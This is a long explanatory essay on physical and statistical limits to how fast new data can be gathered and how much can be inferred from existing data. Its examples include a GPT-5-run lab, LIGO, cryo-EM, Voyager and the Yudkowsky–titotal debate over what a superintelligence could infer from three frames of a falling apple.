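# Limits on the speed of gathering data about the physical world

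## What it means to gather data faster

Knowledge of the physical world rests on measurements, such as counts of particles, photographs of the sky, blood samples, and records of who fell ill and when. Each one takes time, equipment and material. Someone has to choose what to measure, obtain a specimen and an instrument, wait for the process under study to finish, and turn the result into numbers. People debating artificial intelligence disagree about how much these steps can be shortened, because AI systems may come to do the reasoning in research much faster than people do. The most extreme case in that debate is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that reasons far better and faster than the best humans in every field.

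A system that needed no time to think would still need time to gather some kinds of data. Finding out whether a new alloy survives a year in a furnace, for instance, would take a year, unless someone found a shorter test that reliably predicts the result of the year-long one, or old furnace records already answered the question.

In mathematics, the wait could nearly vanish. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, an essay from Los Alamos National Laboratory, points to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 after posing about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model. OpenAI says an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of machine thinking. Some of the proofs may contain errors, and human review now lags behind the output, but no physical process interrupts the search. Most other sciences do have to wait for physical processes,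 because "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model," as DeBardeleben writes.

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly imagined that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045 and asked what happens the next day. His answer was "not much". He argued that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This is a good argument that discoveries would take time, but it doesn't show how much. Kelly himself hoped that such a machine would speed up discovery significantly.

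### Experiment and observation

Scientists get their evidence by "collecting and producing" results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009). Collecting roughly corresponds to observation, and producing to experiment. In an experiment the investigator changes something and records what follows, while in an observation she records what would have happened anyway. Because every experiment also involves looking at something, Boge, in *Re-Assessing the Experiment/Observation-Divide*, uses "field observation" for the kind of observation that contrasts with experiment.

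Philosophers disagree about whether experiments give better evidence than observation. In *Intervention and Experiment*, Mikhalevich describes a received view that active intervention is what makes a study an experiment, and she disputes that intervention as such makes the evidence better. Whoever is right, the difference between experiment and observation affects how fast data can be gathered. An experimenter can start the process when she likes and run a thousand copies of it at once. An astronomer who studies eclipses can add telescopes but can't make eclipses happen more often.

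### Throughput and latency

In a laboratory, "faster" commonly means either higher throughput or lower latency. Throughput is the number of measurements or experiments completed per unit of time. Latency is how long one experiment takes from start to result.

A laboratory can complete many tests a day even when each test takes a long time. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to find cheaper mixtures for making a protein without living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and the machines dispensed them into plastic plates with 384 small wells, kept them warm and measured how much protein had formed. In six months the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, or about 160 mixtures a day, though each mixture generally sat in an incubator for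 20 hours. A second set of incubators might have doubled the daily count without shortening the incubation.

The wait was not always 20 hours. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in for up to 30 hours, so pressure on throughput made latency worse. Other plates went into a shaking incubator for only 6 hours, depending on which instrument was free. The waiting time therefore depended on the choice of protocol as well as on the reaction.

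Throughput is usually easier to improve than latency, because buying another machine increases throughput but doesn't make the first machine finish sooner. Patterson (2004) compared four computer technologies over 20 to 25 years and found that bandwidth, the throughput of data, had improved by a factor of 120 to 2,200, while latency had improved by a factor of only 4 to 20. Cells or alloys may behave differently, but latency seems unlikely to be easier to reduce in experiments on them.

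### How the time adds up

If all the experiments needed to answer a question could run at the same time, the answer would arrive after one latency. Often they cannot, because the investigator does not yet know which later experiments are worth running. A round is a batch of experiments that run at the same time and whose results she needs to choose the next batch.

The protein project went through six rounds. GPT-5 designed the first without any data from the laboratory. In that round, copies of the same mixture on the same plate gave readings that varied by more than 40%, which revealed a fault in the measurements. The staff changed several stock solutions, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. In the second round, GPT-5 kept suggesting ingredients that were not on its list, so the staff bought those that were for sale and added them for later rounds. The staff would still have needed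 to make these corrections if the first round had been larger.

The time to an answer is then, to a first approximation:

time to an answer = number of rounds × (deciding + preparing + the process itself + reading out)

Deciding means analyzing the last results and designing the next batch. Preparing covers everything that must happen before the process can start, such as making specimens, ordering material, waiting for a free instrument and passing a safety review. The process itself is the growth, reaction, decay or illness under study. Reading out turns its result into usable data. The formula assumes that rounds do not overlap and leaves out one-off work such as building a new instrument.

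A hypothetical project has 20 rounds. Each round takes 2 days for deciding, 5 for preparation, 10 for the process and 3 for readout.

| Case | Rounds | Days per round | Total days | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 20 | 2 + 5 + 10 + 3 = 20 | 400 | 1 |
| Instant decisions | 20 | 0 + 5 + 10 + 3 = 18 | 360 | 1.1 |
| Also tenfold faster preparation and readout | 20 | 0 + 0.5 + 10 + 0.3 = 10.8 | 216 | 1.9 |
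| Also half as many rounds | 10 | 0 + 0.5 + 10 + 0.3 = 10.8 | 108 | 3.7 |

The speed-up factor is the old duration divided by the new one. Infinitely fast thought, used only to make the same decisions sooner, saves 40 days out of 400. If robots also do the preparation and readout ten times faster, the total falls to 216 days, of which the process takes 200. Making preparation and readout another ten times faster would save only about 14 days, while shortening each run of the process from ten days to nine would save 20.

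The number of rounds multiplies all the other quantities, so halving it halves the total time, however much the others have already been reduced. An investigator can reduce it by thinking better, as distinct from faster, which means choosing more informative experiments or learning more from each result.

The possible speed-up depends on what share of the total time the process takes, and that share varies enormously between real projects. The protein project ran six rounds in six months, or about 30 days per round, and the 20-hour incubation took less than 3% of each round. If all the plates in a round had incubated together and everything else had taken no time, the six rounds would have taken five days, making the project about 36 times faster. The invented project could never be more than twice as fast without cutting rounds or changing the process. The protein project did reduce some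 of the time spent outside incubation, since the last three rounds took two months and the first three must have taken about four. OpenAI's own account of the work, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. These figures fit that description, though most of the time in each iteration went to something other than biology.

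### Three meanings of "without bound"

Speeding up data gathering without bound could mean making ever more measurements per day, waiting ever less time for one answer, or collecting ever more information in total. A limit on one of these need not limit the others.

As the incubators show, the number of measurements per day can grow without shortening the wait for each one. Similarly, a study that follows people for ten years takes ten years whether it includes a thousand people or a million.

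Conversely, a measurement can be quick while time on the instrument is scarce. A particle collision lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but an accelerator has limited beam time, just as a telescope has a limited number of nights. DeBardeleben sketches a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment, in which software agents propose ten thousand compositions and simulations cut these to forty. The program picks six to synthesize, and two fit the instrument schedule. Quicker measurements would help this project only if they freed up places in the schedule.

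Total information is a separate quantity, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. More measurements do not always add many more bits. The protein project tested each mixture in four wells to average out noise. Testing one mixture in four hundred wells would have measured its yield much more precisely but revealed nothing about the others. Sometimes the total is finite however good the equipment. The light from a particular supernova passes the Earth once, and whatever nobody records is lost. A weather station that takes one reading a day has very low throughput, but the information it gathers can keep growing for as long as the station operates.

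### What limits a very capable intelligence

The formula gives the terms but does not explain what limits each one. The best-known list of causes comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a biophysicist by training. Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots hardly help. He proposes asking, in the same way, what runs out next when intelligence is plentiful. He offers five candidates and calls the list a guess.

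The first is the speed of the outside world. Processes in cells and animals run at a fixed pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each builds on the last. In the formula, this covers the process and the number of rounds.

Amodei's second factor is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

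Another factor is intrinsic complexity, by which he means that some systems are chaotic and hard to predict. In a chaotic system, a small initial error ε grows roughly as ε·e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a constant of the system. A forecast stays within a tolerance Δ until t = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/ε). Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the initial measurement therefore extends the forecast by only 2.3/λ, so even vast amounts of extra data can improve it very little.

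The fourth factor is constraints from humans: laws, clinical trial rules, people's habits, and the harm a careless experiment could do. These mostly lengthen preparation, although trial rules can also set how long the process must run. The fifth factor is physical law, which Amodei describes as a starker version of the first. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

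The five overlap, and Amodei says that the first three are entangled in biology, but they are still useful for ruling out extreme positions. Amodei rejects two. The first is that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He objects that building hardware and running biological experiments take time no matter who is in charge. The second is that real-world data or social factors already set the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this worry seriously, though he doubts that they fully hold it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very capable people would make much faster progress, especially if they could direct laboratory work as well as analyse its results. He bases this on his experience as a biologist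 and offers no measurements.

Amodei's distinction between the short run and the long run matters more for the speed of data gathering. A constraint that is fixed this year may loosen later, because intelligence can be applied to the constraint itself. Researchers may learn to get data from cells in a dish that they can now get only from live animals, build an instrument that collects the missing data, or reform how trials work. Amodei therefore expects the other factors to limit intelligence at first, but less and less as it finds ways around all of them except physical law. In the invented project above, the ten days of the process are fixed only until someone finds another process that answers the same question.

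He still expects some waiting. Experiments have a certain latency, he argues, and must be repeated a certain "irreducible" number of times to teach what logic alone cannot, though a great many may run in parallel. This is the same formula with a minimum number of rounds, and he bases his guess that biology could advance about ten times faster on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, grant that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results, but they put the minimum much lower. They think reasoning can replace much of the experimenting, because a good enough reasoner will often find the answer in observations already made.

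## Physical limits on measurement

A set of observations contains a limited amount of information, however good the reasoner, and physics limits how fast new observations can add to it. These limits come from noise, quantum mechanics, the speed of light, and the damage some measurements do to their specimens. Engineers have already come close to some of these limits, but others are so far beyond present instruments that they hardly slow anyone down.

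### Noise and averaging

Noise is variation in a measurement that does not come from the quantity being measured. An experimenter can reduce its effect by repeating the measurement and averaging. If each reading has noise of typical size σ, and the readings are independent, the average of N readings has

error = σ/√N

Random errors partly cancel, so the sum of N of them grows only as √N, and the error in the average of N measurements shrinks as 1/√N. Ten times the precision, which is one more decimal digit or about 3.3 bits, therefore takes a hundred times the data.

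Suppose an effect is one hundredth the size of the noise in a single reading. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at "five sigma", when the effect is five times as large as its error. Noise alone would produce a result that large about once in 3.5 million experiments. To reach five sigma, the error has to fall to 1/500 of the noise in a single reading, which takes 500², or 250,000, readings. At one reading a second, the experiment takes just under three days. At one reading a day, it takes 685 years, unless the experimenter can run many copies at once. Doubling the instrument's speed halves the time, but halving its noise cuts the time to a quarter, because the experiment then needs only 62,500 readings.

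Averaging does not reduce error that the readings share, such as the error from using the same slightly inaccurate thermometer. When every pair of readings has a correlation of ρ, the error of the average never drops below σ√ρ. In this example, a correlation of one in ten thousand would keep the error at least as large as the effect, no matter how many readings the experimenter took. Looking for the source of the shared error would then be more useful than collecting more readings.

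### How much an analysis can extract

Averaging is only one way to analyse readings, and a cleverer method might do better. Statisticians can calculate how much better. They use a quantity called Fisher information, which measures how strongly the readings depend on the unknown value. If p(x|θ) is the probability of getting the reading x when the true value is θ, the Fisher information in one reading is

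F = ∫ (∂p/∂θ)² / p dx

If a small change in θ hardly changes which readings turn up, F is small and each reading reveals little. The Cramér-Rao bound then gives the smallest possible error for any unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average, from N independent readings:

Δθ ≥ 1/√(N·F)

For noise that follows a bell curve, F is 1/σ², so the bound is σ/√N, which plain averaging achieves. A superintelligence given only the 250,000 readings could not make a more precise unbiased estimate than their average.

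It could still gain in other ways. Real noise often has more large errors than a bell curve would predict. For noise with a sharp peak and long tails (a Laplace distribution), the median of a large sample is as precise as the mean of a sample twice the size, so an analyst who recognised the shape of the noise and used the median would need half the data. Prior knowledge, such as a theory that confines θ to a narrow range, also helps, because the bound covers only the information in the readings. An investigator can also change the experiment to give each reading a larger F, up to the limit set by quantum mechanics.

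### Quantum noise

Photons arrive at random times, so even a perfect laser and detector give a noisy signal, an effect called shot noise. An interferometer splits light into two beams, recombines them and measures how far one has shifted against the other. With N independent photons, the error in that shift is about 1/√N, the standard quantum limit. Atomic clocks have the same problem because each atom gives one of two results at random when the clock reads it. *Bayesian Frequency Metrology with Optimal Ramsey Interferometry in Optical Atomic Clocks* (2025) calls the resulting noise the most fundamental limit on a clock's stability.

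The standard quantum limit applies only to photons or atoms that behave independently. Physicists can entangle the particles so that their results are correlated. The error can then fall as 1/N, where N is the number of particles, which is the Heisenberg limit. For a million photons, the standard quantum limit allows an error of about one thousandth and the Heisenberg limit about one millionth.

Losses destroy most of this advantage. Demkowicz-Dobrzański, Kołodyński and Guță (2012), in *The elusive Heisenberg limit in quantum enhanced metrology*, calculated the best possible result when noise acts on each particle separately. If an interferometer transmits a fraction η of its light, then for large N:

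- ordinary laser light gives an error of 1/√(ηN);
- the best entangled light gives an error of at least √((1−η)/(ηN)).

Entangled light therefore improves precision by a factor of at most 1/√(1−η). With 90% transmission (η = 0.9) the gain is at most about 3.2, and with 99% it is at most 10. The error still falls only as 1/√N, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many photons. To keep the full advantage with a million photons, an engineer would have to reduce losses to roughly one photon in a million.

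Squeezed light shows why losses matter so much. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum for the combined uncertainty in a light wave's phase (its timing) and its amplitude (its strength), but physicists can reduce one at the cost of increasing the other. When some of the light goes missing, ordinary quantum noise takes its place. If V is the variance of the squeezed property, with ordinary light as 1, the variance after losses is

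V′ = ηV + (1 − η)

Even perfect squeezing (V = 0) leaves a variance of 1 − η. The review *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of light squeezed to a hundredth of the variance of ordinary light. Losing half of this light raises the variance about fiftyfold, to roughly half the ordinary value.

Quantum error correction, a technique from quantum computing, could restore the 1/N scaling, according to the same review. But *Achieving the Heisenberg limit using fault-tolerant quantum error correction* (2026) points out that one faulty measurement of one particle can be enough to bring the precision back to the standard quantum limit. Theorists are asking whether a scheme could tolerate such faults. If one could, the constant-factor bound would apply only to today's methods, and the Heisenberg limit would be the only one remaining.

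### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational-wave detectors are where physicists have worked hardest to reduce quantum noise. The two LIGO detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, are interferometers with arms four kilometres long. A passing gravitational wave from the merger of two black holes or neutron stars very slightly changes the length of one arm relative to the other.

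The amplitude of the wave falls in proportion to distance, so a detector with half the noise can detect the same merger from twice as far away. The number of expected events is

events = merger rate × (4π/3)R³ × T

where R is the range and T the observing time, as the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (2026), in *GWTC-5.0*, the introduction to their catalogue, set out. The formula assumes that mergers are spread evenly through space and ignores the expansion of the universe. Doubling the range gives about eight times as many events, though mergers happen no more often than before. The old detector would have to run eight times as long to catch as many.

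Squeezed light at first reduced noise only modestly. *Enhancing the sensitivity of the LIGO gravitational wave detector* (2013) describes an early test at Hanford in which the source produced 10.3 decibels of squeezing, about a tenfold reduction in variance, but the noise variance fell by at most 2.15 decibels, or 39%. By the formula for losses, about 43% of the squeezed light must have reached the photodetector. During LIGO's third observing run, in 2019 and 2020, squeezing reduced shot noise by 2.0 decibels at Hanford and 2.7 at Livingston, which alone raised the expected rate of detections by 40% and 50% respectively, according to *Review of the Advanced LIGO gravitational wave observatories* (2022).

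Livingston's engineers could have squeezed the light harder, but the total noise would have risen. Light with a steadier phase has a less steady amplitude, so it pushes unevenly on the mirrors, which masks low-frequency signals. For the fourth run, which began in May 2023, the engineers added a 300-metre optical cavity at each site so that squeezing steadies the phase at high frequencies and the amplitude at low ones. Squeezing reached 4.6 decibels at Hanford and 5.8 at Livingston, where it roughly halved the noise amplitude at frequencies dominated by shot noise.

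At other frequencies, different kinds of noise dominate. Heat in the mirror coatings is a large source between about 50 and 200 hertz, and ground motion is one of several below 10 hertz. The engineers also replaced mirrors, raised the laser power and blocked stray light. After the second run, analysts used other sensors at the site to identify disturbances and subtract them from the existing data. This extended the range by 20%, which by the cube law is 73% more space.

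In the first run, in 2015 and 2016, the detectors could typically detect a merger of two neutron stars up to 70 to 80 megaparsecs away (one megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years). By the second part of the fourth run, in 2024 and early 2025, that distance had grown to 160 to 170 megaparsecs. For each day that both LIGO detectors were working, the survey covered about 13 times as much space as in the first run. The catalogue now holds 390 events, roughly three quarters of them from the fourth run, according to LIGO's news release *GWTC-5.0* (2026).

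These gains require giving up observing time, because a detector usually can't collect data during a major upgrade. The collaborations write that an upgraded detector "rapidly overtakes" one that kept running. If an upgrade doubled the range, the detector would make up for a year of downtime in about 52 days. The upgrade before the fourth run took longer to make up for its downtime. The break lasted 38 months, and Hanford's range rose from 110 to 160 megaparsecs, which is about three times the volume. At that rate, the detector needed about 18 months of observing to catch up with what it would have observed without the break. The run lasted about 30 months, which was more than long enough.

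### Measurements that destroy the specimen

Some measurements destroy what they measure. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), biologists freeze protein molecules in a thin layer of ice and pass electrons through them to find their structure, but the electrons also break chemical bonds. Scientists have known since the 1970s that the electrons destroy a single molecule before it can yield enough information to reveal its structure (Patwardhan, Henderson and Russo, 2025, *Extending the reach of single-particle cryoEM*). A brighter beam would only destroy it sooner. Biologists therefore take faint pictures of many copies of the molecule and combine them.

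*Pulsed-electron illumination does not reduce beam damage for imaging biological macromolecules* estimates that a specimen can take about 100 electrons per square ångström in total. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom. Fine detail disappears first, and specialists believe that only about the first five electrons per square ångström contribute near-atomic detail, according to *A minority of final stacks yields superior amplitude in single-particle cryo-EM*. The later electrons mainly help the software work out where each molecule is and which way it faces.

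That paper also gives a formula for the number of molecules required. Other things being equal, the number is proportional to

(1/d) · exp(B/2d²)

where d is the size of the smallest visible detail and B measures how much damage, movement and imperfect optics blur the pictures. Patwardhan and colleagues put the theoretical best value of B at 20 to 30 square ångströms. With B at 25, improving the resolution from 3 ångströms to 2 takes about nine times as many molecules. With B at 100, it takes about 1,600 times as many. Reducing the blur can therefore save far more time than buying a faster microscope.

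Imaging more copies of a molecule doesn't help if the molecule is very small. Software must determine the molecule's orientation in each picture before combining them, and a very small molecule scatters too few electrons to show its orientation before the electrons destroy it. *Single-particle cryo-EM* notes that near-atomic detail is still hard to get for molecules below about 100 kilodaltons (the mass of some 100,000 hydrogen atoms).

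Researchers have looked for ways to make each molecule last longer. Doubling the usable dose would be equivalent to doubling the camera's efficiency. Cooling the ice to 13 degrees above absolute zero instead of 80 slows the growth of disorder by a factor of 1.5. Some tried sending the electrons in short pulses on a high-end microscope, but found no reduction in damage. Patwardhan and colleagues saw no reason to expect one, since successive electrons nearly always strike far apart.

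Unlike electron pulses, pulses from an X-ray free-electron laser can record a diffraction pattern before the specimen's atoms fly apart. Each pulse packs a huge number of photons into a few tens of femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). The pulse then destroys the specimen, so experimenters need a fresh crystal for each pulse and typically combine patterns from thousands of crystals. This method gets more information from each specimen, but it still requires many nearly identical ones.

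### Sending data and commands

Data also have to travel from the instrument to whoever analyses them. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that a communication channel has a maximum rate, its capacity:

C = W · log₂(1 + r)

C is in bits per second, W is the width of the available frequency range in hertz, and r is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below C, but no code can do this above C. When the signal is strong, doubling its power adds only about one bit per second for each hertz of W. When the signal is very weak, capacity is nearly proportional to the power received, which falls with the square of the distance.

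Voyager 1, launched by NASA in 1977, transmits at about 23 watts. Even dishes 70 metres across receive only about 160 bits per second from it, according to The Watchers' *Right about now, Voyager 1 is crossing a line* (2026). At that rate, a five-megabyte photograph would take nearly three days to arrive. Shannon's capacity theorem, which limits the data rate of such a link, also applies to a noisy instrument. If the signal is a hundredth the size of the noise, the ratio of signal power to noise power, r, is one ten-thousandth, and a single reading carries at most ½·log₂(1 + r), or about 0.00007 bits.

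A bigger dish would raise Voyager 1's data rate, but it would not make replies arrive sooner. On 18 November 2026 the spacecraft reached a distance of one light-day, about 25.9 billion kilometres, so a command now takes 24 hours to arrive and the reply takes another 24. In *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026* (Strickland, 2025), project manager Suzy Dodd explains that if she says good morning to Voyager at 8 a.m. on a Monday, she gets its response at about 8 a.m. on Wednesday.

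The delay became a practical problem that same week. On 14 November, the mission team learned that Voyager's radio signal was still arriving but no longer carried any data. NASA suspected an onboard computer and expected the diagnosis to take weeks or longer, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. The distance adds two days to every round of tests, so 20 rounds would take at least 40 days even if everything else were instant. The team could save time by sending several tests at once. A newer spacecraft could choose its own next test, but Voyager has only about 69 kilobytes of memory.

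The speed of light hardly limits measurement on Earth. Light could travel halfway round the planet in 0.07 seconds, and it crosses a ten-metre laboratory in 33 billionths of a second. Either delay would have been negligible compared with the 20-hour incubation in the protein project.

### How close instruments come to the limits

Radio signals already travel at the speed of light, and the best modern codes come close to Shannon's capacity, so there is little left to gain from either. Squeezed light is also near its limit in at least one gravitational-wave detector, the smaller British-German GEO600, which has an overall transmission of 62%. Demkowicz-Dobrzański and colleagues calculated that squeezing could reduce its error to 0.62 of the classical value at best, and the measured figure was 0.67. They used a much simplified model of the detector, but their estimate suggests that stronger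 squeezing would have added little unless the engineers also reduced the losses.

LIGO has more room to improve. Livingston's 5.8 decibels of squeezing is close to the 6 decibels that *Ground Based Gravitational Wave Astronomy in the Asian Region* (2020) gives as the goal of the current upgrade. But the lasers at both sites can deliver more than 140 watts, and the detectors take in only about 60, because tiny absorbing spots on the mirrors and unstable alignment make higher power hard to control. Doubling the power would reduce shot noise by about 30%. High squeezing is also hard to maintain. *LIGO Detector Characterization* (2026) reports that squeezing at Hanford reached 4.5 decibels or more for only 4% of observing time in the first part of the fourth run and 27% in the last part. Over the same period, failing equipment reduced the detector's observing time.

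Atomic clocks have passed the standard quantum limit but remain far from the Heisenberg limit. *Clock precision beyond the Standard Quantum Limit at 10⁻¹⁸ level* (2025) reported a precision of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸, or an error of one second in about 29 billion years, using squeezed groups of roughly 30,000 strontium atoms. For that many atoms, the Heisenberg limit is about 170 times lower than the standard quantum limit. Clocks will probably not close most of that gap for some time, because entangled atoms lose coherence especially easily.

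The gap in cryo-EM is wider and has less to do with quantum mechanics. In theory, about 700 to 1,000 pictures of identical rigid molecules are enough for a resolution of 3 ångströms. Microscopes now collect millions, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that the final structure sometimes uses 0.1% of them or less. Cameras account for part of the waste, since they often record the finest detail only 20% to 40% as efficiently as a perfect detector would. Most of it comes from sample preparation, because proteins drift to the surface of the water before it freezes and many unfold there. The best subsets of pictures may already be close to the theoretical minimum, according to *A minority of final stacks yields superior amplitude in single-particle cryo-EM*. If so, keeping nearly every molecule intact could, in the worst cases, reduce the number of pictures needed about a thousandfold with existing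 microscopes.

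## How much can be learned from data already collected

LIGO's analysts extended their detectors' range by 20% without new observations, by cleaning up old recordings. When an analysis of old data can answer a question, nobody has to prepare a new experiment or observation, wait for it and read out the results. A superintelligence that could answer most questions this way would rarely have to wait for new measurements, so it matters how much unused information existing data contain.

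### The case that people waste most of their data

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) uses a short story to argue that a very large amount can be learned from data already collected. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second. After about a month and a half, they have delivered 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. A second grid arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. Physicists work out that the grids are pictures of objects in five-dimensional space, and then infer how the objects move. From the fifth picture on, each one looks almost exactly as they expected.

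The senders turn out to be slow and rather unintelligent aliens, and the humans stand for an AI inside its builders' computer. The humans have had decades to think about data that the aliens regard as a moment's worth. Even so, they later learn much of the aliens' physics by reading papers about the aliens' experiments.

Yudkowsky argues that Einstein was far from using his sensory data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by its third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. Noticing acceleration takes at least three frames, since one gives a position and two give a speed. He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

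He accepts that one bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that repeated data add nothing. But a reasoner who rules out half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation needs only about 30 observations to find the right one among a billion, compared with about 72 for one who rules out a quarter each time.

For the upper limit, Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that covers every hypothesis a computer program could express. A program of L bits starts with a weight of about 2^(−L), so simpler hypotheses count for more, and each observation updates all the weights. No real computer could carry this out. Yudkowsky argues that when people hear that there is a limit, they assume it must be close to what humans already achieve.

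A rough count of bits seems to support him. A small webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits. One reader who defended the passage guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. Three frames would then hold more than 2,700 times as many bits as the laws.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied that most of those bits are useless for the purpose. Successive frames are highly correlated, so once a viewer knows the apple is speeding up steadily, the twenty-first frame adds very little. A 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on also records many bits, but they reveal almost nothing about the room.

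The other difficulty is isolating the effect of interest. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, but a video of two apples falling side by side shows them moving towards the ground, not towards each other. titotal calculated the attraction between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart. The force is Gm²/r², where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of each apple and r the distance between them. Some of the post's figures are wrong, apparently because titotal forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass to get the acceleration.

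| Quantity | titotal's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the apples | 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they meet, with no other forces | 5 days | 1.2 days |
| Unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, per century | 38 arcseconds | 43 arcseconds |

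These corrections do not change the conclusion. If a pixel covers a millimetre of the scene, 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel. An apple dropped from one metre falls for less than half a second, and in that time the attraction would move it only about 0.003 nanometres. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, seven billion times the attraction. Averaging many videos might not help, because two apples side by side can change the flow of air in a way that draws them together, and every video would share that error. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

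Several other explanations would fit the video. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple. Even a viewer who guessed the Earth was there could not tell how its pull depends on distance. Over a one-metre fall, an inverse-square force grows by 0.3 parts in a million and an inverse-cube force by 0.5. General relativity and Newton's theory differ even less, by about one part in a billion at most.

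Readers of the post pointed out that considering a hypothesis is not the same as confirming it. titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give Newton's law a high probability and general relativity a decently high one, but Yudkowsky had claimed only that it would be considering general relativity. titotal answered this weaker claim by saying that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the right equations, and that the knowledge matters only if someone could use it. This goes too far, because a short list of serious candidates is useful even when nobody can yet choose between them. With such a list, an investigator can go straight to the experiment that would decide between the candidates and skip several rounds of testing.

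Whether general relativity would make the short list depends partly on how simple it is. One reader argued that someone fluent in the geometry of curved space could find it about as simple as Newton's theory. Newton's theory is easier to compute with, but a law can be simple to state even if it is hard to compute. titotal conceded that general relativity might be the simplest explanation for someone who already knew electromagnetism and special relativity (Einstein's earlier theory of space and time), but three frames of an apple contain neither. Another suggestion was that the superintelligence could learn about electromagnetism from the colours and reflections on the apple, but a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, far too few to reconstruct a spectrum.

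A hypothesis that explains the video also has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics, and this description could be much longer than the laws. The defender of the passage thought it might take about a megabyte. Three raw frames are less than three megabytes, and much less after compression, so most of the surplus of data over what the hypothesis requires disappears. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that three frames would make general relativity probable, looks wrong, though his weaker claim could still be true, since nobody can run the test.

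### What no analysis can add

Rival hypotheses are identifiable if some analysis of the data could distinguish between them. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simple case in which they are not. A man says that he has three siblings, that the first is male and that the second is female. No intelligence could work out the sex of the third from this statement.

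Bayes' rule shows why. For two hypotheses A and B,

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

If A and B give the same probability to every possible result, the fraction is always 1 and the odds never change. For example, footage from a camera in a small closed room would look the same whether the room was standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space at 9.8 metres per second squared. A million more frames would not change the odds, but opening a window would show where the room was.

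Information theory has a more general version, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the state of the world, Y the data, and Z anything that someone computes from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose that two hypotheses are equally likely and that a reading points to the right one 90% of the time. One reading provides 0.53 bits about which is true. No calculation on that reading can raise this to 0.54, but a second independent reading raises it to 0.74.

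The inequality leaves much room for a better reasoner to learn more, partly because it covers only what someone computes from Y alone. A real reasoner also has other data. The man's Facebook page might have photographs of all three siblings, and an AI that had studied the scientific literature would bring centuries of other people's measurements to the video of the apple. The essay argues that a superintelligence without such knowledge is impossible, because intelligence consists largely of patterns learned earlier.

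Data also often contain information that nobody has managed to extract. An encrypted message may determine its plain text completely and still be unreadable. The essay's example is the shortest route through a list of cities, which follows entirely from the map. Its claim that a couple of hundred cities would already be too many for an exact answer is true of trying every route, since 200 cities allow about 10³⁷² of them, but in 2006 mathematicians used much better methods to find the shortest route through 85,900 points and prove that it was the shortest. How much a reasoner can learn from existing data therefore depends heavily on its methods, up to the limit set by the inequality.

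### Einstein's old evidence

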